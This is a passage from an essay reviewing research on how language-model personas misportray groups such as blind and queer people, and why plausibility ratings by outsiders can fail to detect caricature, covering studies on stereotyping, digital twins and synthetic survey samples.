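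When researchers cannot easily consult members of a group, they sometimes ask people close to them instead. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, interviewed ten caregivers and professionals about simulated people with Down syndrome. The interviews suggested that stereotypes could come from the tone of the text and the design of the interface as well as from the model's training data. The participants also struggled to agree on what counts as a stereotype. For example, people often describe those with Down syndrome as cheerful and affectionate, which is flattering but not true of everyone with the condition.

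Wu and colleagues consider caregivers a reliable source when people with Down syndrome cannot give feedback themselves, and cite research in which caregivers reported accurately on several aspects of quality of life. But caregivers can have different priorities from the people they care for. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the idea of misportrayal, note that relatives of autistic people may push for medical treatment when autistic people would prefer better accommodations and less stigma. A caregiver might therefore recognise a persona's daily routine but misjudge what preferences it should have.

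### Closer to outsiders or to insiders?

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models portray groups as their members do or as outsiders imagine them. They surveyed 3,200 people about 16 identities in the United States. For each identity, 100 insiders spoke for themselves and 100 outsiders imitated a member of the group. The researchers also told four models from 2023, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, to speak from each group's perspective and answer the same questions 100 times per identity. One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society, and others asked about political topics such as immigration.

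The researchers removed phrases that named the identity, then used six measures to test whether each model's answers were closer to the insiders' or the outsiders'. Two measures compared wording, two compared meaning, and two compared positions on a five-point scale, for example from conservative to liberal. The wording measures rely on the distance between two sets of words $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of words in both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{number of words in } A \text{ or } B}.$$

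Suppose a model playing a blind woman writes "touchscreens make me nervous". A sighted person imitating a blind woman writes "screens make me nervous", and a real blind woman writes "touchscreens annoy me". The model's answer and the imitation contain five different words between them and share three, so the distance is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. The model's answer and the real one also contain five different words but share only two, so the distance is 0.6. This measure therefore places the model closer to the imitation. The researchers also counted pairs of neighbouring words. They compared both wording and meaning in two ways, using the average distance to everyone in a group and the distance to the closest match.

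With six measures and four models, each question produced 24 comparisons. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the models were significantly closer to outsiders than to insiders.

| Group portrayed | What it is like to belong to the group | Two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary people | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| White people | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |

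Wang and colleagues suggest that online text about these groups often comes from outsiders. White people seldom comment on being white, while outsiders often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The models showed no such tendency on narrower tasks, such as explaining whether a comment was toxic.

Giving a model a typical name instead of a label helped in some cases. Answers it wrote as "Darnell Pierre" were often closer to what Black men had written than answers it wrote as "a Black man". The designer can't use this method, because no name indicates that someone is blind.

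The results in the table are weaker than they look. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because all six measures used the same answers, and the counts do not measure the size of the differences. Insiders and outsiders often did not differ significantly, so a model could be closer to the outsiders without being far from the insiders.

The category of impaired vision was also broad and included low vision and colour blindness. When asked about immigration, GPT-4 wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". If many of the insiders were colour-blind, much of the measured error may come from treating impaired vision as near-total blindness. The models would still have misportrayed the group that the researchers recruited, but the error would be weaker evidence of how well they portray blind people.

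One of the researchers read several sets of answers from human participants and estimated that six of the 100 outsiders imitating non-binary people had used a language model, compared with two of the 100 insiders. The researchers left these answers in the data. Six answers hardly affect an average over 100 people, but they could matter for the measures that use only the closest match, because a model's answer may well be closest to text that another model wrote.

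### Have newer models improved?

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models, but researchers still cite the 2023 results. *StereoTales* (2026), for example, cites them as evidence that language models misportray and flatten groups. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist as long as models learn to produce likely text from online writing that rarely identifies its authors. They don't claim this about other kinds of training, such as on text labelled with its author's identity.

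More recently, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared newer models with people in an experiment on affordable housing and found that the models produced too little variety within groups. The models also made errors about supporters of particular parties, although one model came close to the human result for how owning a home changed people's reactions to a project's distance from where they lived. The study did not include outsiders' imitations, so it cannot show whether the models' errors resembled those of outsiders.

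### Would outsiders approve of outsiders' errors?

If a model makes the same mistakes as outsiders, outsiders may fail to notice them. Suppose most sighted people would expect a blind woman to be nervous about a touchscreen, while most blind women would be annoyed and look for a workaround. A model that had learned from sighted people's writing would make its persona nervous. The persona would then match what sighted raters expect, and recruiting more of them would not reveal the mistake.

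This inference is plausible, but no study seems to have tested it directly. Wang and colleagues measured how similar the texts were and did not ask anyone to rate the models' answers. To test it directly, researchers could measure how far simulated answers are from real insiders' answers, then ask insiders and outsiders to rate the simulated ones. If the inference is right, outsiders should rate the inaccurate portrayals higher than insiders do.

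People may recognise a cliché in someone else's writing even if they would have used it themselves. The laypeople in Lazik and colleagues' study found the AI personas more stereotypical, and the annotators in Bangladesh preferred real answers from groups they mostly did not belong to.

Insiders may also be less strict than the inference requires. In Arsal and colleagues' street-crossing test, blind judges were better than sighted ones at recognising genuine accounts, but not at rejecting imitations. If ratings of personas follow the same pattern, blind raters might give the nervous woman much the same score as the designer's colleagues. The blind raters' advantage would appear only if the designer also showed them answers from real blind women.

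## Can a plausibility rating detect a caricature?

Readers may find a caricature realistic because they easily recognise the group in it. If so, exaggeration would raise a persona's score. This might be one reason the sighted colleagues rated the simulated woman's reply about the oven so highly.

### Drawings that beat an accurate likeness

The clearest evidence that exaggeration can improve a likeness comes from experiments with faces. Researchers measure how far each feature of a face departs from an average face, then enlarge every departure by the same proportion. If the average nose is 50 mm long and a politician's is 54 mm, a caricature with 50% exaggeration gives him a nose of

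$$50 + 1.5 \times (54 - 50) = 56 \text{ mm}.$$

An anticaricature shrinks the departures instead, so the face looks more ordinary.

*Identification and ratings of caricatures* (Rhodes, 1987) reports that people identified familiar faces faster from caricatures than from accurate line drawings, and slowest from anticaricatures, which play down a face's distinctive features. They were right about equally often with all three, and they rated a caricature as the best likeness. *Visual processing of facial distinctiveness* (Benson and Perrett) also reports that people preferred exaggerated drawings of famous faces, and that distinctive faces needed less exaggeration than ordinary ones.

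The effect on likeness is much smaller with photographs. *Perception and recognition of photographic quality facial caricatures* tested seven famous faces and found that the best likeness was exaggerated by only 4.4% on average. That would lengthen the politician's nose by about 0.2 mm. The advantage of caricatures was greater when people were more familiar with the faces, so knowing the original well does not seem to stop people from preferring an exaggeration.

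*Manipulation of colour and shape information and its consequence upon recognition* (2000) found that exaggerating the colour or shape of a face by 40% made it easier to recognise, but people who had time to look did not necessarily choose the exaggerated image as the best likeness. For shape, they preferred a face slightly more ordinary than the real one. Raters may therefore miss a mild caricature even if they notice a gross one.

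This evidence is all about individual faces, for which an accurate picture exists. Nobody seems to have exaggerated a written persona by degrees and asked raters which version seemed most realistic. But research on how people judge descriptions of others gives a more direct reason than the face studies do to expect a similar effect with personas.

### What seems typical and what is common

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

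Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to representativeness, which is how well a case matches a person's idea of a category. Linda does not resemble a typical bank teller, and adding that the teller is a feminist makes the description fit her better. When other students ranked eight statements about Linda by probability or by resemblance, the average rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98). The error was less common when students chose which statement to bet on for a chance to win $10 (56% made it), and when graduate students with statistical training rated how likely each statement was (36%).

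Some psychologists have objected that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case the students made no mistake. But if so, the result is more relevant to personas, because people who rate a persona's realism are judging how plausible it is. Suppose 30% of blind women would be nervous about the oven, and half of those would ask a relative for help. A persona who is nervous matches 30% of blind women, while one who is nervous and also asks her daughter for help matches at most 15%. Raters may still find the second persona more realistic, because the added detail fits their idea of a blind woman.

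People can know that a trait is rare in a group and still find it typical of that group. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 105 people which was more representative of a Hollywood actress, 65% chose divorcing more than four times over voting Democratic. Of 102 others, 83% said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often. Frequent divorce seemed typical because people believed it was much more common among actresses than among other women. A rater who scores a persona for realism could be judging either how representative its traits are or how common they are, and we can't tell which from the score.

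Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They propose that a trait comes to mind more easily the higher its ratio

$$\frac{\text{share of the group with the trait}}{\text{share of a comparison group with the trait}},$$

and that people then overestimate how common such traits are. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, but people think of Floridians as old because that share is higher than elsewhere in the United States. Similarly, people picture the Irish as red-haired although only about 10% are.

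What seems typical depends on the comparison. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that someone who compares the Irish with the Scots will think of Catholicism before red hair. By the same logic, a sighted rater who compares blind people with sighted people may think first of canes and guide dogs, while a blind rater who compares one blind woman with another may think of very different things.

To test the model, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people 25 cartoon girls beside 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. In one version, 13 girls wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. Some participants saw boys with the same mix of colours, while others saw boys with blue shirts in place of the green ones, so only girls wore green. Changing the boys' shirts affected what people remembered about the girls. The share who named a group's less common colour as its most common rose from 35% to 46% when only that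 group wore it.

The model also fits surveys of political opinion, in which people overstated the difference between liberals and conservatives in 109 of 111 comparisons. In most cases, the model predicts that people exaggerate a real difference, which Bordalo and colleagues call a "kernel of truth". A caricature is hard to fault when the difference it exaggerates is real. For example, blind people may well be more likely than sighted people to worry about touchscreens, so a portrayal that overstates this worry can still seem plausible.

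### A hundred believable women

Suppose that 10% of blind women control their kitchen appliances by voice, compared with 2% of sighted women. The designer generates a text from each of 100 simulated blind women, and all of them mention doing this. No single text contains a mistake, since one in ten real blind women could have written it, but together the texts overstate the habit tenfold.

Ratings of single texts cannot detect this fault, however much the raters know. Let $r_1$ be the average realism score of texts that mention voice control, $r_0$ the average score of texts that don't, and $s$ the share of texts that mention it. The average score of the whole set is

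$$s \times r_1 + (1 - s) \times r_0.$$

The table compares three sets of 100 texts under two assumptions about what raters prefer.

| Texts that mention voice control | Average if $r_1 = 4.6$ and $r_0 = 4.2$ | Average if $r_1 = 4.2$ and $r_0 = 4.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (caricature) | 4.60 | 4.20 |
| 10 (accurate) | 4.24 | 4.56 |
| 0 (habit missing) | 4.20 | 4.60 |

The caricature gets the highest average rating if raters prefer the distinctive trait, and the set that leaves out the habit does if they prefer what is common. The accurate set falls between them in both cases, because the average rises or falls steadily as $s$ increases. Raters who know that both kinds of women exist may give both kinds of text the same score, but then all three sets get the same average. A rater could also reject every text that mentions voice control, but that would mean rejecting one in ten real blind women.

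Raters can notice the fault when they look at several texts together and consider whether the mixture is right. If 10% of blind women use voice control, the chance that three real blind women picked at random all use it is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. A rater who knew the true share would be suspicious after the third text. But a rater who believed the share was 60% would expect three in a row about 22% of the time, and would need to see many more texts before noticing anything odd. Showing raters the whole set therefore helps only if they know roughly how common the trait is or have real data to compare the set with.

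Errors of this kind occur in real simulations. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, filled an artificial social network with 500 simulated Americans. They based the personas on answers to an election survey and included statements such as "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of what each person loves and hates. The simulated people formed almost no ties across party lines, even though half of every feed came from an algorithm that favoured posts by the other party. In real Twitter data, 20–33% of ties cross party lines. A reader who saw one simulated Democrat following only Democrats would have found nothing wrong.

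When Michailidis and Santos removed the lists of loves and hates and the statements of party identity from the personas, ties across party lines increased. There was no clear difference when they removed the same statements only from the public profiles that other simulated users could see. They conclude that the model, GPT-4o mini, treated each statement about a person as an instruction to follow. They expect the problem to persist in newer models but did not test one.

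Adding believable detail can make a set of personas less accurate. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six models to generate about a million personas. The simplest contained only facts such as age, sex, race and state, which the researchers drew from census data. For the others, a model added a job and income, then political views and personal quirks, or wrote a whole life story. The more a model wrote, the further the simulated votes in American presidential elections moved from the real results. With the most detailed personas from one model, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election.

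This makes people more alike instead of exaggerating what sets a group apart, so it is not strictly a caricature. But raters who read one life story at a time would miss it for the same reason. Li and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the personas, but raters might even prefer the detailed ones, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's students preferred the feminist bank teller.

### Measuring caricature without raters

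In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) present a way to measure caricature in a set of texts by computer. They consider human ratings of believability useful for entertainment but a poor test of a simulation, because people are more likely to believe stereotypes about groups they have less personal experience with. They take this claim about stereotypes from earlier psychology research and did not test it on people rating simulated people.

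Their definition of a caricature has two parts. The text must be distinguishable from what the model writes for an unspecified person, which they call individuation. It must also exaggerate the persona's defining characteristics at the expense of the topic. Individuation alone does not count, since some groups do hold different opinions. Applied to the oven, the method would work as follows:

1. The researcher has the model write 100 comments about the oven as a blind woman. For comparison, the model also writes 100 comments about the oven as "a person" and 100 comments as a blind woman with no topic.
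2. A classifier, which is a program that sorts texts into categories, learns to tell the blind woman's oven comments from the unspecified person's. The researcher then tests it on comments it has not seen. If the two sets were alike, it would be right about half the time, so a clearly higher score shows individuation.
3. The researcher finds the words that best distinguish the blind woman's comments without a topic from the unspecified person's comments about the oven. These might be "cane" and "independence" on one side, and "temperature" and "timer" on the other. A language model converts the words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, which gives a scale running from the topic to the persona.
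4. The researcher measures where each set of comments falls on this scale.

If $T$ is the average position of the blind woman's oven comments, $D$ that of the unspecified person's oven comments, and $P$ that of the blind woman's comments without a topic, then

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{T - D}{P - D}.$$

With invented positions of $T = 0.2$, $D = -0.1$ and $P = 0.3$, the result is $0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75$. The simulated woman's comments about the oven would be three quarters of the way from how anyone else would talk about it to how she talks when she has no topic.

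Cheng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4, with 15 personas and dozens of topics. The classifier could distinguish every persona from the unspecified person. When the model wrote comments for an online forum, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and low for men and women. One simulated nonbinary person, commenting on a guide to reading guitar music, called learning an "empowering journey" that "transcends the limits of gender", while a simulated man wrote that the guide's step-by-step explanation had helped him.

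Exaggeration was greatest on broad, uncontroversial topics, with health scoring highest, and fell as topics became more specific. A question about one particular oven may therefore produce less caricature than one about kitchens in general.

A low exaggeration score does not mean a portrayal is free of stereotypes. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman without an assigned topic, one of its comments praised a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning routine easier, yet the simulated women still had low scores. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend other tests as well. The scores also involve no text by real people, so although they show that GPT-4 brought up gender far more when writing as a nonbinary guitarist than as a man, they don't show how often real nonbinary guitarists bring it up.

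### Later measures and newer models

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five newer open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. The researchers counted words that were unusually common for a group compared with white or male personas, trained a classifier to recognise each group, and measured how much the texts within a group differed in meaning.

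Nonbinary personas again did worst, with the most distinctive words and the least variety. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also did poorly compared with those of other ethnic groups. "Resilience" was a frequent distinctive word for Black personas, and "heritage" was one for several other groups. Either word could appear in a real person's profile, so a rater who read only one profile would have little reason to object.

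The smallest of the five models, OLMo 2 7B, did best, while two larger ones, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, had the most distinctive words and the least variety. The models relied less on stereotyped words when the prompt presented the persona's background as an interview, or gave a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" instead of a label such as "a Hispanic woman".

Lutz and colleagues also had the models answer survey questions and compared their answers with those of real respondents. In 88% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability above 99.9% to a single option. It often identified a group's most popular answer, so many of its individual answers would look sensible, but it reproduced almost none of the disagreement within the group.

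### What LGBTQ+ raters recognised

Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2026), in *Unequal Voices*, examined how models write about queer people in everyday situations. One prompt told the model to play a person with a given identity and asked about holiday plans. A model playing a heterosexual or cisgender person (someone whose gender matches their sex at birth) might talk about a family gathering. In one example, Gemma 3, playing a gay man, complained that his aunt had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend".

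The researchers removed identity words from 204 such texts by Gemma 3 and 204 by Llama 3.3. Half of each set came from prompts about queer people. Three LGBTQ+ raters read each text and rated the person portrayed from 1 ("Definitely non-queer") to 5 ("Definitely queer").

Raters can be right by luck, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many texts contained a clear signal. It assumes that raters choose at random between "queer" and "not queer" when a text contains no clue, and that they answer with some fixed accuracy when it does. For Gemma 3, the best fit was that 38% of the queer texts contained a clear signal, which raters recognised 99% of the time. On these figures, the expected share of queer texts that all three raters would call queer is

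$$0.38 \times 0.99^3 + 0.62 \times 0.5^3 \approx 0.45.$$

That is about 45 of the 102 texts, including about eight that raters would agree on by chance. For Llama 3.3, the estimated share with a clear signal was 74%.

These estimates count the scale's midpoint, "undecided", as a vote for "queer" because the researchers found that this made their estimates more stable. Counting it as "not queer" hardly changes the results for queer texts, which become 37% and 70%, but it changes the results for non-queer texts much more. The raters' estimated accuracy on Llama 3.3's non-queer texts rises from 71% to over 99%, which suggests that they answered "undecided" for many of them. If so, raters who see no clue do not choose at random, and the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

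The raters in this study could often recognise a queer character without any identity words, but nobody asked them whether the character was realistic. A rater might recognise the gay man from the remark about his aunt and give him a high score for realism for the same reason. The raters also included no outsiders, so the study cannot show whether heterosexual readers would have recognised more or fewer of the queer characters.

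A simple program that only counts words detected more than the raters did. In the same kind of conversation, it correctly labelled 94% of the queer texts by each of the two models. It had learned from thousands of labelled examples which words a model uses more often for each group, a pattern that is hard to see in any single text. Part of its success may come from a bias towards the label "queer", since about two thirds of the identity labels in the prompts were queer. But it also correctly labelled 83% of Gemma 3's texts about people described as straight or cisgender, and 76% of those about people with no such description, so this bias cannot fully explain its accuracy.

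The results for two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5, were less clear. The program correctly identified 79% and 81% of their queer texts in these conversations, but only about a third of the texts about people with no stated sexuality or gender identity, so its tendency to label texts as queer probably mattered more here. A separate comparison of topics still found differences between queer and other personas for all four models in all five situations tested, which included medical appointments and letters of recommendation.

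Caricature extended beyond queer personas. The words that Qwen3.5 used most distinctively for people labelled straight or cisgender included "electrician", "sports" and "plumbing".

### What if the groups really differ?

A portrayal can be easy to recognise because it is accurate. Ghosal and colleagues accept that models may reasonably mention discrimination more often when portraying queer people in a conversation about discrimination. They argue that a neutral question about work or holidays should produce similar topics for everyone, but they did not test this assumption by asking real people the same questions. Some gay men do have an aunt who ignores their boyfriend, and they might mention her when asked about the holidays.

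Lutz and colleagues rely on a similar assumption. They cite earlier research to argue that race and gender alone seldom distinguish real people's self-descriptions. They also treat any text not in English as a sign of stereotyping, because the prompts were in English. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups. But some Hispanic Americans write their profiles in Spanish, and without a sample of real profiles, we can't tell whether 10.5% is too high.

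Their survey results show that personas with stereotyped self-descriptions can still give fairly accurate answers. Hispanic personas had more stereotyped self-descriptions than most, but in the best model their survey answers were closer to real people's answers than those of white personas were (a distance of 0.13 versus 0.15 to 0.16, where zero is a perfect match). Recognisability and inaccuracy therefore have to be judged separately, and only judging inaccuracy requires evidence about real people.

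The voice-control example shows what that evidence must include. In each row of the table, 2% of real sighted women use voice control. The last column divides the gap between simulated blind women and real sighted women by the gap between real blind and sighted women.

| | Real blind women | Simulated blind women | Simulated gap ÷ real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caricature | 10% | 100% | 12.3 |
| Accurate, hard to recognise | 10% | 10% | 1 |
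| Accurate, easy to recognise | 90% | 90% | 1 |

A classifier would easily recognise the simulated women in both the first and third rows. Only a comparison with the figures for real women shows that one set is a caricature and the other is accurate.

For the queer personas, researchers could ask real queer and non-queer people about their holiday plans, remove the same identity words, and mix their answers with the simulated ones. The same raters and program would then judge all the texts. If the raters also found a clear signal in 38% of the real queer texts, Gemma 3's result would not suggest exaggeration. If they found one in only 5%, the signal would be appearing more than seven times as often in the model's texts as in real ones. Including heterosexual raters and asking all raters to score realism would also show whether exaggeration makes a character more believable, and to whom.

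How researchers recruit the real people would affect the answer. A model prompted to play "a gay man" is given one fact about him and may reasonably treat it as relevant. A real gay man answering a general survey has no such prompt, but he may mention being gay more often if he knows that researchers chose him for that reason. A blind woman testing an oven for a panel of blind users will probably say more about her blindness than one shopping for an oven. Before collecting real answers for comparison, the designer has to decide which of these situations the simulation should reproduce.

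## Which ways of checking a portrayal are more reliable?

The table compares six ways the designer could check the oven persona. Most of them require real answers from blind women.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix real and simulated texts and ask which are which | Differences visible in a single text | Wrong proportions | Real texts on the same subject |
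| Let insiders question the simulation | Missing practical knowledge | Wrong proportions | Insiders' time |
| Put a whole simulated set beside a real one | Too little variety, wrong proportions | Answers matched to the wrong people | A fair sample of real texts |
| Test raters on items with known answers | Raters who know little about the group | Ignorance of subjects outside the test | Real data for the test items |
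| Ask the person portrayed | Errors about that person | Errors about everyone else | That person's time |
| Compare with withheld answers or behaviour | Errors about individuals, averages and spread | Anything nobody measured | A survey or an experiment |

### Mixing in real texts

Including real texts lets researchers mark judges' answers right or wrong, because they know which texts are real. In *Point of Order* (2025), crowd workers read excerpts of four consecutive utterances from real and simulated meetings. They correctly identified only 44.5% of the simulated excerpts. They could still have had some ability to tell the two apart if they accepted real excerpts as human more often than simulated ones.

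Experts can be just as easy to convince. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), expert annotators read six-turn excerpts from 50 real and 50 simulated interviews. They rated the realism of the simulated participants 3.51 on average and that of the real ones 3.34, a difference that could be due to chance. A designer who had collected ratings only for the simulated participants could not have known that real people score no higher.

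The choice of judges can reverse the result. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), the study that imitated one person from private messages, the five strangers preferred one simulation's replies to the real ones, but the seven acquaintances preferred the real ones. But acquaintances can be wrong. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) cites another test in which models that imitated specific people fooled those people's acquaintances 48.3% of the time.

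Asking raters whether each text is real is a better test than asking which of two texts seems more human. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out that real people's answers vary, so they lose a direct comparison with a simulation that always gives the answer raters prefer. If raters expect blind women to score the oven 3 out of 5, a simulation that always gives 3 will beat Ana's 1 and Dora's 5.

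A mixed test also needs enough judgements. In the street-crossing experiment, blind judges' sensitivity corresponds to about 68% correct, and sighted judges' to about 59%. To have an 80% chance of showing that judges beat guessing, a researcher would need nearly 60 independent judgements at 68% accuracy and about 250 at 59%. Six colleagues who each read two texts would give only 12 judgements, too few to settle the question.

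When judges detect the simulation, the researcher still has to find out how they could tell. Real women may make typing errors that a model doesn't, for example, so judges could identify the model even if it portrays women's experiences accurately. Matching the texts for length and spelling removes some of these clues, and asking judges for their reasons reveals others.

### Questions and whole sets

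Insiders who can ask questions can look for practical knowledge that a short text leaves out. The designer could have blind women chat with the simulated woman and with a real blind woman, without telling them which is which. The comparison is necessary because some questioners will doubt even the real woman.

Someone questioning a model can still accept a fluent answer about a device that neither of them has used. *ScreenAudit* (2025) notes that language models can guess how an interface will respond to people with different abilities, but cannot try it with a screen reader (software that reads a display aloud). The researchers therefore connected the model's analysis to a real screen reader running the app.

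Neither test shows whether the simulated women differ from one another as much as real women do. To find out, the designer would have to compare a whole set of simulated women with a whole set of real ones. Bao and colleagues compared ten sets of simulated conversations with human ones. In all ten, one utterance implied another more often than in the human conversations, and fewer pairs of utterances were logically unrelated. However, the people in the human conversations were crowd workers playing assigned personas, so a simulation that matched them would not necessarily match real teachers or dog trainers.

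Comparing whole sets also exposes exaggeration. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested synthetic surveys, the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith and colleagues, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

### Testing the raters first

If the designer has to rely on raters, their results on items with known answers are a better guide than their confidence. Suppose each rater first judges texts whose origin the designer knows. If raters make independent errors, and misjudge real and simulated texts equally often, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability $p$ is

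$$w = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A rater who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero. The 80% rater therefore outvotes three 60% raters combined, but not four.

Short tests give unreliable weights. On a 20-item test, a quarter of raters whose true accuracy is 60% will score 70% or more by luck. The formula also gives too much weight to a group of raters who share a false belief, because it treats their votes as independent. Knowledge of one subject may not carry over to others. Couples who had discussed some of their opinions were better at predicting only those opinions, so the test items for the oven persona should be about kitchens and appliances.

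### Asking the person portrayed

When an AI simulates a named individual, that person is the obvious judge of its accuracy. Recording their answers separately and then comparing them with the simulated ones is safer than showing them the simulated answers first, which may lead them to accept anything reasonable or flattering.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with 1,052 American adults. Each participant discussed their life and views with an AI interviewer for about two hours, then completed surveys, economic games with real money and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview. In the study's current version, Claude Opus 5.5 received different amounts of information about each person and predicted answers the researchers had withheld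 from it.

The table shows how often each method matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows how much of the gap each method closed between the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers.

| Prediction based on | Matches | Share of the distance |
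|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Most persona prompts contain only demographic facts, which hardly improved accuracy over giving everyone the same answer. Interviews helped a lot, partly because the interviewees had directly stated the answer to about one question in ten.

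The study became known for an earlier figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the simulation's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, not the share of answers the simulation matched. This kind of ratio can make a poor simulation look good. By the same calculation, always giving the most common answer would score $59.3 / 79.5 = 75\%$.

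People's own consistency is not quite a ceiling either. Suppose someone is undecided and answers "yes" with a probability of 80% each time. Two of their answers will agree with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68,$$

but a simulation that always says "yes" will be right 80% of the time. So a simulation can match a person more often than they match themselves, without knowing anything more about them than which way they lean.

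Simulations could predict individuals well and still misrepresent the group. Simulated answers had 70% of the real spread when based on demographic facts alone and 87% when based on interviews and surveys. In the experiments, simulated effects were typically 4.9 times as large as the real ones, even with the richest information. The simulations did even worse in the economic games, where the extra information did not improve predictions of how people would share or risk money, and no prompted simulation did clearly better than predicting the average choice for everybody.

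Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. The researchers collected the data and ran the initial analyses before the company existed. They have published their code, but other scientists cannot obtain the interviews.

### What other digital twins have shown

An independent group found much less benefit from rich personal data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins from people's answers to over 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.63, the twins averaged 0.748 and personas based only on demographic facts averaged 0.746. The twins were better at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, but their average correlation was only 0.20,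 compared with 0.15 for the demographic personas.

The gap between the two studies probably has several causes. Park and colleagues used a newer model, and their survey-based simulations predicted answers to a survey partly from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, such as whether a person would share a particular article. A designer who wants to know how blind women will react to an unfamiliar oven has a problem more like the one Peng and colleagues studied.

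Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' mean answer was, on average, 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean. They calculate that a random sample of about ten people would estimate the human mean roughly as well. If the same held for blind women's answers about ovens, the designer could get similar accuracy by surveying about ten randomly chosen blind women.

Newer models still have difficulty portraying individuals. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. On one set of tasks, the digital twins' overall accuracy was 68–72%, but most correlations with individuals' answers were below 0.30, and about half were no better than a random baseline. In a scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, five of the models refused it less than 10% of the time.

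Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the twins using real answers from some of the participants. Forcing the simulated answers to match the distribution of the real ones made predictions of individuals worse. A statistical correction based on regression, which estimated each question's typical error, brought the averages into line but did little to improve those predictions. A set of personas can therefore be adjusted to pass a comparison of distributions without getting much better at predicting individuals.

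### Specific groups are harder

Most persona prompts describe a group, so the accuracy of simulated groups matters more to most users. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers and tested 45 models on them. A score of 100 means that a model predicts the distribution of answers perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than assuming every option is equally popular:

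$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance from model to people}}{\text{distance from equal shares to people}}\right).$$

If 80% of people would buy an oven and the model predicts 62%, the model is off by 18 points, a 50% guess is off by 30, and the score is 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. Ten models scored below zero.

Five leading models all did worse when they simulated a specific group than when they simulated the general population on the same questions. Each model's average loss was between 1.3 and 4.6 points. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points) and smallest for groups defined by gender (1.2). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the loss on ordinary questions is probably smaller. None of the groups was defined by disability.

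Later models do better on some surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5.5 was given a few examples, about 3% of its predicted answers to new questions would have had to change to match the real distributions. On opinion surveys, it predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 81% of the time, compared with 84% for the study's own specialised model. A statistical model that used only demographic data was right 77% of the time, so much of this accuracy did not require a language model.

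Other recent tests are less favourable. Smith and colleagues report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Elections let researchers compare synthetic responses with how people voted. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that synthetic data typically missed the margin in 14 races by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight has an interest in that result because it sells surveys of real people, but anyone can check the election results.

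### When an AI judge helps

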